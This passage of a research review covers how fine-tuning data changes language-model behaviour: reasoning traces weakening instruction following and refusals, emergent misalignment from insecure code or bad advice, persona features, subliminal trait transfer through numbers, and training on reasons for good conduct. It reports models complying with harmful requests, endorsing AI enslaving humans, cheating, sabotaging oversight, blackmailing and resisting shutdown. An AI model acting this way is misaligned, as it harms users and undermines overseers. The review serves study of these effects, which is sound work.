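Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in maths, so a small maths gain makes any loss on other tasks look large. On the non-reasoning tests, the model given SFT without traces lost less than the one given SFT with traces, averaging 29.0 against 21.1. Its index is worse, at −250 against −41, only because its maths gain was small.

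### A dip and a recovery

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 maths problems with correct traces by Qwen3-32B. After one pass, maths improved and instruction following got worse, much as Huan and colleagues had found. They then continued training to eight passes and repeated the whole run with three random seeds.

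| Updates | MATH | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average tokens per IFEval response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 28,300 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 8,900 |
| 320 (four passes) | 94.9 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 4,200 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 3,800 |

The response lengths in the last column probably explain much of the dip. The software cut responses off at 32,768 tokens, so an average of 28,300 suggests that most responses after 20 updates never finished. The model had learned to reason at length but had not yet learned to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues saw something similar when their models learned to complete their answers through repeated passes.

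A smaller learning rate kept IFEval scores low for longer. At a fifth of the original rate, the model scored 40.5 after one pass through the data and 41.6 after two, close to the 42.3 that Huan and colleagues report for SFT with traces. Their model may have been tested before its score recovered. That doesn't explain the result for their other SFT model, because it trained on direct solutions, not long traces. Ren and colleagues also trained on direct solutions, but their model's IFEval score rose, and neither paper explains the difference.

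The recovery also depends on the model. These are the IFEval scores for four others trained on the same traces:

| Base model | Before | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.8 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 38.5 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 51.1 | 46.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 55.2 | 42.3 |

Granite only partly fits the pattern of dip and recovery, though the paper presents it as a clear example. Its reasoning scores fit the pattern, and its MATH score rose from 74.5 to 92.9, but its IFEval score fell to 26.5 and then recovered only about half of the loss. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or lost ground on every test, and its responses stayed long.

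More training doesn't always help either. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell broadly, including in maths. Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jin and others with the opposite curve, in which performance on unfamiliar tasks rose and then fell. They suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. They also cite a 2026 study by Lin and others in which smaller learning rates better balanced performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In the short runs by Ren and colleagues, however, a smaller rate did more damage.

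Ren and colleagues compared RL with SFT, using the same maths questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, while results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to how the reward is set up. In runs by Fu and colleagues, RL on maths alone also cut Qwen2.5-7B's strict MathIF score by a third, so training on a model's own attempts doesn't guarantee that it keeps its other skills.

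This evidence casts serious doubt on the general claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises. It does still support the narrower warning that a short run of SFT on maths can badly damage a model's other behaviour, and that a maths score won't show the damage.

### Refusals

Refusals fared worse than the other skills. Ren and colleagues gave three of their models 300 harmful requests before and after training. All three complied much more often after SFT on maths reasoning traces. The increase was much smaller when the team removed the traces and trained only on the solutions to the same problems.

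The base models often refused in a sentence or two. After training on traces, the models typically began with warnings, justified complying as they reasoned (for example, because the request might serve an educational purpose), and then complied. A phrase-matching program found this pattern in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Yong and Bach and by Mao and others, that found the same behaviour in other reasoning models.

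The comparison with and without traces is good evidence that the traces cause the damage, since the problems and final solutions were identical. The reason is less certain, but Ren and colleagues propose that traces teach a model a general habit of looking for ways around obstacles, and that the model then treats refusal as another obstacle. Across checkpoints, the talking-round pattern had a correlation of 0.98 with the rate of compliance. But longer reasoning also has more room for the phrases that the program counts, and both measures may simply change as training progresses.

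The training set may also offer a simpler explanation, since none of its traces ended in a refusal and the model never saw reasoning used to decline a request. Developers can add traces that do, as in the safety examples in Dolci Think.

### Reasoning itself, or what the data leaves out

The same study offers the best evidence on what causes the loss. Ren and colleagues compared the maths traces with three other datasets of about the same size, none of which was designed to teach a model to follow constraints. The first three columns of scores are from IFEval.

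| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B | AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 14.7 |
| Maths with traces | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 |
| The same, traces deleted | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 | 17.0 |
| The same problems, human-written solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 | 14.0 |
| Countdown puzzles with traces | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |

With the problems and final solutions held fixed, adding reasoning traces to the training data lowered IFEval scores by three to seven points. This is the closest estimate of how much the reasoning itself reduces instruction following. For Qwen3-14B, adding the traces also raised the AIME score by 49 points.

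The human-written solutions did far more harm, even though they contained no long reasoning. Many are terse or skip steps, and a model trained on them learns to answer that way. Subject matter also had an effect. Qwen3-14B scored 73.7 on IFEval after training on about 20,000 code traces, about five points higher than after training on maths.

These models all started as base models, so the table shows how much instruction following they gained during training, not how much a trained assistant would lose. The customer-support experiment by O'Neill and colleagues is a better guide to that loss. In that experiment, training on narrow data without any reasoning traces more than halved an assistant's IFEval score.

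If the omission of instruction data matters most, adding it back should help. MathIF offers a rough comparison between two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, both built on Qwen2.5 with SFT alone. DeepSeek's distilled model, whose training examples were about a quarter general tasks, met all the constraints on 42.6% of prompts. The s1 model, trained only on reasoning problems, did so on 21.0%, even though it started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. DeepSeek's training set was also 800 times as large, so the general examples can't explain the whole difference.

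The Olmo 3 report gives Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores of 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, compared with 78.7 and 23.8 for the same DeepSeek model. Olmo's post-training included requests with precise constraints, answered with reasoning traces, and RL that rewarded the model for meeting constraints. The base models differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it does rule out the strongest reading of MathIF, that a model that reasons at length must be bad at following instructions. Olmo's lead is about three times as large on IFBench as on IFEval, so it isn't limited to the familiar constraints in IFEval.

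It is less clear how much instruction data a reasoning mix needs and when to add it. Akter and colleagues saw IFEval scores drop after fine-tuning on long answers alone, which suggests that some short answers are worth keeping, but doesn't show what proportion. The Olmo 3 and A.X K1 pipelines don't establish the best order for adding the two kinds of data.

A thinking switch lets a developer avoid part of the problem, because the model can skip the trace when a request doesn't need one. It also allows a cleaner test, with reasoning turned on and off in the same model. Li, Yu and colleagues found that turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode lowered its score from 90.6 to 90.2 on IFEval and from 69.8 to 69.0 on ComplexBench. These losses are far smaller than the 16 points that Llama 3 8B lost when a prompt told it to reason. Anthropic's training data isn't public, so it is unknown why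 the losses are so small.

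## Experiments in which narrow training data changes general behaviour

Ren and colleagues found that training on maths traces weakened refusals, although the traces contained nothing harmful. Training on deliberately bad examples can have much wider effects, even in conversations unrelated to the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this emergent misalignment, a name they introduced in a 2025 preprint. In these experiments, a misaligned answer is roughly one that could harm people or expresses hostility towards them.

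### Insecure code with and without an excuse

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to read and change the copy.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. The team also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm and dropped incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The model suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, and wrote in another answer that AI should enslave humans.

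The team also trained three kinds of control model:

- One learned secure code.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.
- One learned the same insecure code, but in response to users who asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

None of the control models became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because only the requests differ, while the responses are identical. Since flawed code can help a teacher who asked for it but harm a user who expected working software, Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intention the examples imply, not from the code alone.

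That reading is plausible, but this control does not rule out a simpler one. A request for flawed code already makes flawed code more likely, so the response has a lower loss and training changes the model less. This may be part of the reason the teaching examples did less damage.

A related experiment shows that the prompt used in training can also limit where a behaviour appears without stopping the model from learning it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code with a system message that called the assistant malicious and evil. Without that message, the models behaved normally, but they gave misaligned answers when told "You are evil" and, to some degree, when told that they wrote insecure code.

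The second control shows that emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusals. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming hostile in ordinary conversation. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to harmless requests.

### Bad advice and reasoning models

Code isn't essential to the effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.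 When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

A dataset can cause misalignment even when only part of it is bad. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, 25% wrong health advice was enough to cause some misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75%.

Reasoning models are also affected. *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and others, 2025) reports that training on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice made Qwen3-32B and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 broadly misaligned.

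Wang and colleagues got the same result by training o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. A grader rewarded inaccurate answers, so the model had no bad responses to copy. In the fine-tuning experiments, the wrong answers came from a model that had been told to be wrong, and a student model trained on them might pick up more than the errors. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than text. The model still became misaligned, and a version that OpenAI had not trained for safety became more misaligned.

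The reasoning traces changed too. Before this training, o3-mini's traces often included a statement that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, they sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". These references appeared on many more prompts in models rewarded for wrong advice than in models rewarded for correct advice. They are what one would expect if the persona caused the misaligned answers, but they don't prove that it did, because a trace can contain steps that don't support the answer.

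More realistic training had a narrower effect. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Wrong answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

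### How reliable the rates are

The 20% figure is for GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues found that about 50% of answers were misaligned in the newer GPT-4.1 and almost none were in weaker models. In an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, the rate stayed below about 8% throughout training.

Asking for answers inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A base model trained on insecure code answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. But in this format, insecure code is hard to distinguish from a misaligned answer. For example, one answer was a script that displays the message "join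 my cult", which could count as either.

Low rates of misaligned answers are difficult to interpret because harmless data can produce them too. *Position* (2026) trained models on two sets of preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, and sampled 150 answers to each of eight questions. A judge model marked 54 of 918 coherent answers as misaligned for the first set (5.9%) and 47 of 1,039 for the second (4.5%). An earlier study found 4.0% after training on misaligned code. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment can arise from benign data. Alternatively, the judge may give low scores to answers that are merely crude or strange.

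*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured misalignment rate shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. A single rate also can't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become less capable. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, along with capability, coherence and refusals. It also pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

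Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four correct examples per step. Misalignment fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported fast repairs at first, but found that differences in response length explained most of them. Once the responses were matched for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. This doesn't show that length explains the OpenAI result, but it makes a similar check worthwhile.

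These objections are strongest against rates of a few percent. They are weaker against the GPT-4o result, where the gap was 20 points and training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour. Even in that result, the average includes large differences between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations (the numbers it computes inside its layers) on each question before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. The outcome therefore depends on the starting model as well as the new data.

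### The persona explanation

One explanation of emergent misalignment, like the superficial alignment hypothesis, starts from the idea that a base model can imitate many kinds of speaker. On this account, fine-tuning shifts the assistant towards whichever character best fits the examples, and the assistant also takes on the rest of that character's behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model starts with 99% of its weight on a helpful character, which slips an unrequested flaw into 1% of its programs, and 1% on a malicious character, which does so in 80%. After one flawed program, the malicious character's share is

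(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 45%

After a second example, the malicious character's share is more than 98%. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters write it equally often, so the malicious share stays at 1%. This matches the control in which users wanted the code for teaching.

The calculation overstates the effect, since GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time after training on 6,000 examples. It also leaves out a third character, the careless programmer, who writes insecure code without wishing anyone harm. The code alone could come from either a malicious or a careless programmer, so the persona explanation also needs a reason why training favours the malicious one.

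Wang and colleagues looked for the personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activations had risen most after training on wrong answers. They then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

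The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features related to sarcasm. The toxic-persona feature was already more active in models trained on only 5% bad data, though these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

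The team chose these features partly because they affected the test, so some of their apparent effect may come from the selection. Later work makes that less likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and subtracting features returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and compared them with random ones, which gives better evidence of a cause than finding directions only in models that are already misaligned.

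Anthropic researchers reached a similar result in 2025 with "persona vectors", directions that correspond to character traits. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting these vectors changed the level of emergent misalignment, both during and after training.

An assistant can take on a character's traits even when the training data doesn't show the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant took on some of their traits. In one example, it said it did not want to be shut down. The stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant's character, so the calculation above can't be the full explanation. The model may use some of the same internal features for human characters and the assistant.

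A newly trained behaviour may spread further when the training context is closer to the assistant's usual persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) first used 8,000 ordinary web texts to teach models to respond under a special prompt much as they normally would. It then trained a new behaviour under that prompt. In all nine conditions, the first step made the behaviour less confined to the prompt. For cheating under a "competitor" persona, the measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

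Behaviour learned from narrow data can also spread in a fairly regular way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the rate of a persona's behaviour on prompts like the training data often predicted its rate on other prompts. The two rates fell on a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve. As an illustration, one such line would pair a 50% rate on familiar prompts with 16% on other prompts, and 84% with 50%. A model can therefore look safe on unrelated questions early in training and change quickly later.

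### An easier solution than the narrow one

The idea that the model may have learned a persona doesn't explain why training would favour one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared two ways for a model to fit the same harmful data. It can become harmful in general, or give bad answers only on the training subject. Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution. To get the narrow one, the team had to add a loss term that penalised changes in the model's other behaviour.

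The general solution had a lower loss, even after accounting for the size of the change to the model, and was less easily disturbed. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a post about the same work, a model with the narrow solution drifted back to the general one when training continued without the penalty.

This account can fit with the persona explanation. Pretraining may have given the model a direction for harmful characters in general, but none for characters who are harmful about medicine and otherwise kind. The account also helps explain the case of the careless programmer, since training may select the character that takes the smallest change to reach rather than the one a person would think most likely.

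*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disagrees more sharply with the persona account, which holds that the model still represents different characters well but harmful fine-tuning moves the assistant towards a bad one. The paper argues that this fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning on harmful data while forcing the model to preserve how it plays each character. If the assistant still becomes harmful, the collapse isn't necessary for the harmful behaviour. For now, the steering experiments favour the persona account, because adding one direction to an undamaged model is enough to produce the behaviour.

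### Preferences passed on through numbers

Training data doesn't have to contain harmful text to make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained another copy of GPT-4o on 14,927 of the resulting sequences. That copy gave misaligned answers, mainly when the question had the same format as the training data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, so a reader could have noticed something odd.

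Cloud and others removed that clue in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told a teacher model, for example, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only properly formatted numbers and trained a student model on them without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

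Cloud and others found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, and a simplified calculation shows why that might matter. Suppose both start from the same parameters and the teacher has since changed by a small amount d. Its output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J gives the effect of each parameter on the output. A small training step towards the teacher's output, using squared error and a step size η, changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

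d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

which can't be negative. So the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. A student that starts from other parameters has a different J, and the overlap could be positive, negative or zero. The calculation is only a guide here, since the teacher's preference came from its prompt and the student trained on sampled numbers.

Newer experiments suggest that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small base models from the Pythia family, mostly with 160 million parameters, and others from the OLMo family. They trained students with many settings and counted how many preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

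| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some of the signal was simply how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5 to 36% did.

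The training method affects the result too. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call the effect a LoRA artifact. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so it can't always be a LoRA artifact, though theirs was a base model with 160 million parameters and Nief and colleagues mainly used an assistant with 7 billion.

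Nief and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on context may matter more in practice, because a test with the wrong prompt could miss the transfer completely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system message that identified the student as ChatGPT. At rank 8, wolves appeared in 97.9% of the student's answers about animals when the test used the same message, but in 0.9% when the message identified it as Qwen.

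For some traits, the student may also learn the topic without learning the teacher's opinion of it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked to name an animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers said cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's opinion did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

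Removing suspicious words from a distilled dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that the teacher's traits are gone. The risk seems greatest when a developer trains a model on text from another version of the same model. Olmo 3 learned from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose base models differ from its own, so transfer of this kind should be weak. But ordinary prose can carry a trait in many more ways than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and others and by Aden-Ali and others, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. A developer can filter the text, choose a teacher with a different base model, and compare the student with one trained on a neutral teacher's data.

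### Training on the reasons for good conduct

If training on bad examples can change a model's behaviour beyond their subject, training on good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that sometimes misbehaved when given a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Their main measure averaged results across three fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

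The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted a temptation to act unethically. Next, they told the model that wrote the training responses to think carefully about ethics and honesty, and removed this instruction before training. These responses discussed why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often ignored it. Finally, they made a dataset in which the assistant faced no temptation and instead advised users who had a dilemma of their own.

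| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises users about dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice set worked as well as training on a set 28 times its size, even though the larger set was much more like the test. It also gave the best results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test is riskier because it can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

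The "reasons" in these datasets were explanations in the visible response, not reasoning traces, so the experiment compares two kinds of instruction data.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons, because the instruction also asked for transparency and deference to people, which could have improved the actions too. In the advice set, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values and character Claude should have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would delete the explanations from the finished responses and train on what remained, much as Ren and colleagues deleted traces from maths solutions.

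Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of explanations in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about how the models should behave and why. Two models trained on different explanations could end up with different values after fine-tuning on the same examples. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

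A few words in the training data can make a model apply a behaviour more widely. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a model trained on maths solutions with boxed final answers mostly didn't box its answers to other questions. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the habit spread to questions about gifts and technical problems. The paper calls this sentence a reason, but it is a rule with a stated scope. Some of the benefit of training on "reasons" may come from telling the model how widely an example applies.

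*Open Character Training* (2025) trained character in open models of under 10 billion parameters, partly on text in which the models reflect on their own character. It warns that its model-based graders could make the evaluation circular, and calls for human raters and other judges.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Few of the stories resembled the test scenarios, but training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect this training to stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it.

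## Measurements inside the model and of how much information fine-tuning adds

In the experiments so far, researchers judged training data by what a model wrote after training. They can also measure how training changes the model's parameters, token probabilities and activations, or how many bits it takes to give the model a skill.

### Size and spread of the updates

In *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, Li and colleagues made the only direct comparison of instruction and reasoning data based on measurements inside the model. They computed gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient.

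They looked at four matrices in each attention layer, called query, key, value and output. A standard decomposition splits the gradient of each matrix into separate directions and gives each direction a strength, its singular value σ. Two numbers then describe the update:

nuclear norm = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

effective rank = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The nuclear norm measures the size of the update, and the effective rank measures how many directions it is spread over. An update with singular values of 1 and 1 has a nuclear norm of 2. Each value has a share of 0.5, so the sum in the exponent is 0.693 and the effective rank is 2. An update with singular values of 9 and 1 has a nuclear norm of 10. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.325 and the effective rank is 1.38. The second update is five times as large but more concentrated in one direction.

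The table gives averages over the layers of Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the Magpie requests, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both sets of traces.

| Training examples | Nuclear norm, query | Effective rank, query | Effective rank, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, easiest requests | 1.8 | 124 | 152 |
| Magpie, hardest requests | 1.8 | 153 | 195 |
| GSM8K problems with traces | 1.5 | 203 | 263 |
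| s1.1 problems with traces | 1.3 | 361 | 510 |

Reasoning data produced smaller updates with higher rank, meaning they were spread across more directions. Li and colleagues take the high rank as a sign of richer learning and suggest it may explain how models can learn so much from the 1,000 examples in s1.1.

Response length could produce much of the same pattern. The gradient of each matrix is a sum with one term per token, and each term has rank 1. Suppose every token's term has size 1 and is at right angles to all the others, and the loss averages over the response, as it does here. A response of 100 tokens then has 100 singular values of 1/100, so its nuclear norm is 1 and its effective rank is 100. A response of 300 tokens has the same nuclear norm but an effective rank of 300, whatever the text is about. Real terms overlap, so the effective rank grows more slowly with length. Still,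 the main comparison doesn't match responses for length, and traces for hard problems can run to thousands of tokens.

Results within instruction data raise the same doubt. In WizardLM, an older instruction dataset, the effective rank in the query matrices was 20 for the easiest requests and 133 for the hardest. This nearly sevenfold difference is larger than the 2.4-fold difference between hard Magpie requests and s1.1. So a high effective rank doesn't mark reasoning data as a separate kind, and it may partly reflect answer length, since easy requests tend to get short answers.

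The nuclear norm is plausibly small because easy tokens have small gradients, and averaging over thousands of them dilutes the gradients from hard tokens. In the two-teacher study, about three quarters of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's traces had almost no loss.

Li and colleagues also report that examples with higher scores on four existing measures of data quality produce smaller updates in more directions. This mostly holds, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Magpie examples with the highest scores on one measure produced updates with larger nuclear norms than those with the lowest scores (3.3 against 2.5 in the output matrices).

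They didn't use either number to select training data, so we don't know whether a high effective rank predicts a better model. The DeepSeek and gpt-oss traces from the two-teacher study would make a good test, since they cover the same problems and we already know which set works better.

### Few changed tokens can decide an answer

A more direct approach is to look at which tokens a tuned model chooses differently from its base model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) did this with Llama 2. The researchers had the chat version answer a request. At each point in the answer, they gave the base version the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat version's next token. They then sorted the tokens into three groups by rank. According to Chen, Perin and colleagues' description of the result in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*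 (2025), tuning often changed stylistic tokens.

Chen and colleagues give their own example, in which someone buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The chat model multiplies each price by the number of dozens and correctly answers $694. Its answer has about 85 words, and the paper lists 15 places where the base model would have chosen another token. Most of the tokens at these places organise the answer, such as an opening "To" where the base model would have put a heading mark. One is a digit in the total, where the base model would have written 8 instead of 6 and got $894.

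Counting changed tokens therefore understates the effect of tuning, because one of those 15 determines whether the answer is right. The comparison also favors the base model, which predicts each token from the chat model's preceding words instead of its own. If two models disagreed independently at 5% of positions, only 0.6% of 100-token answers would contain no disagreement (0.95¹⁰⁰), and any disagreement can change the rest of the answer.

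### Changing only the output layer

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of the chat model's advantage a simple correction could reproduce. The last transformer layer of a model produces a vector h, and the output layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They kept all the earlier layers of the base model fixed and trained a correction to W, so that

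scores = (W + ΔW) h

gave probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. The corrected model can't compute anything new inside its layers. It can only make different use of what h already contains.

The table shows scores for two sizes of Llama 2. The last column is calculated from the published scores. AdvBench contains harmful requests, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true and informative.

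| Test | Size | Base | Corrected base | Chat model | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench harm score (lower is better) | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |

Safety seems to need the least information from fine-tuning. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response, where a refusal usually starts, and the correction removed nearly all of the difference there. This doesn't show how well the corrected model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would also score perfectly on AdvBench. The corrected model clearly didn't refuse maths problems, but harmless requests on sensitive subjects would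 be a harder test.

A little training can undo a shallow change. Chen and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke a model's safety training. Attaching their correction to such a model recovered 88% of the lost effect. These results fit the large loss of refusals that Ren and colleagues saw after training on maths traces.

In maths, the correction recovered a little over half of the gain. On the bakery problem, the corrected model set out its steps much like the chat model and got all three products right, but it added them up incorrectly, to $894. This matches the split that Raghavendra and colleagues found between formatting and reasoning mistakes.

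"Superficial" is a slightly misleading name for the correction, since the smaller model's output layer has about 131 million weights. Llama 2's chat versions also went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and they don't write long reasoning traces. These shares therefore describe how an assistant was made in 2023, and we can infer little from them about reasoning data.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

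Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied reasoning models by trying to turn a base model into one without training it. They call the finished reasoning model the thinking model. Their method has three stages:

1. They train a small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its traces. This sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step.
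2. For each category, they find a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the thinking model would write. They add it to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through its layers.
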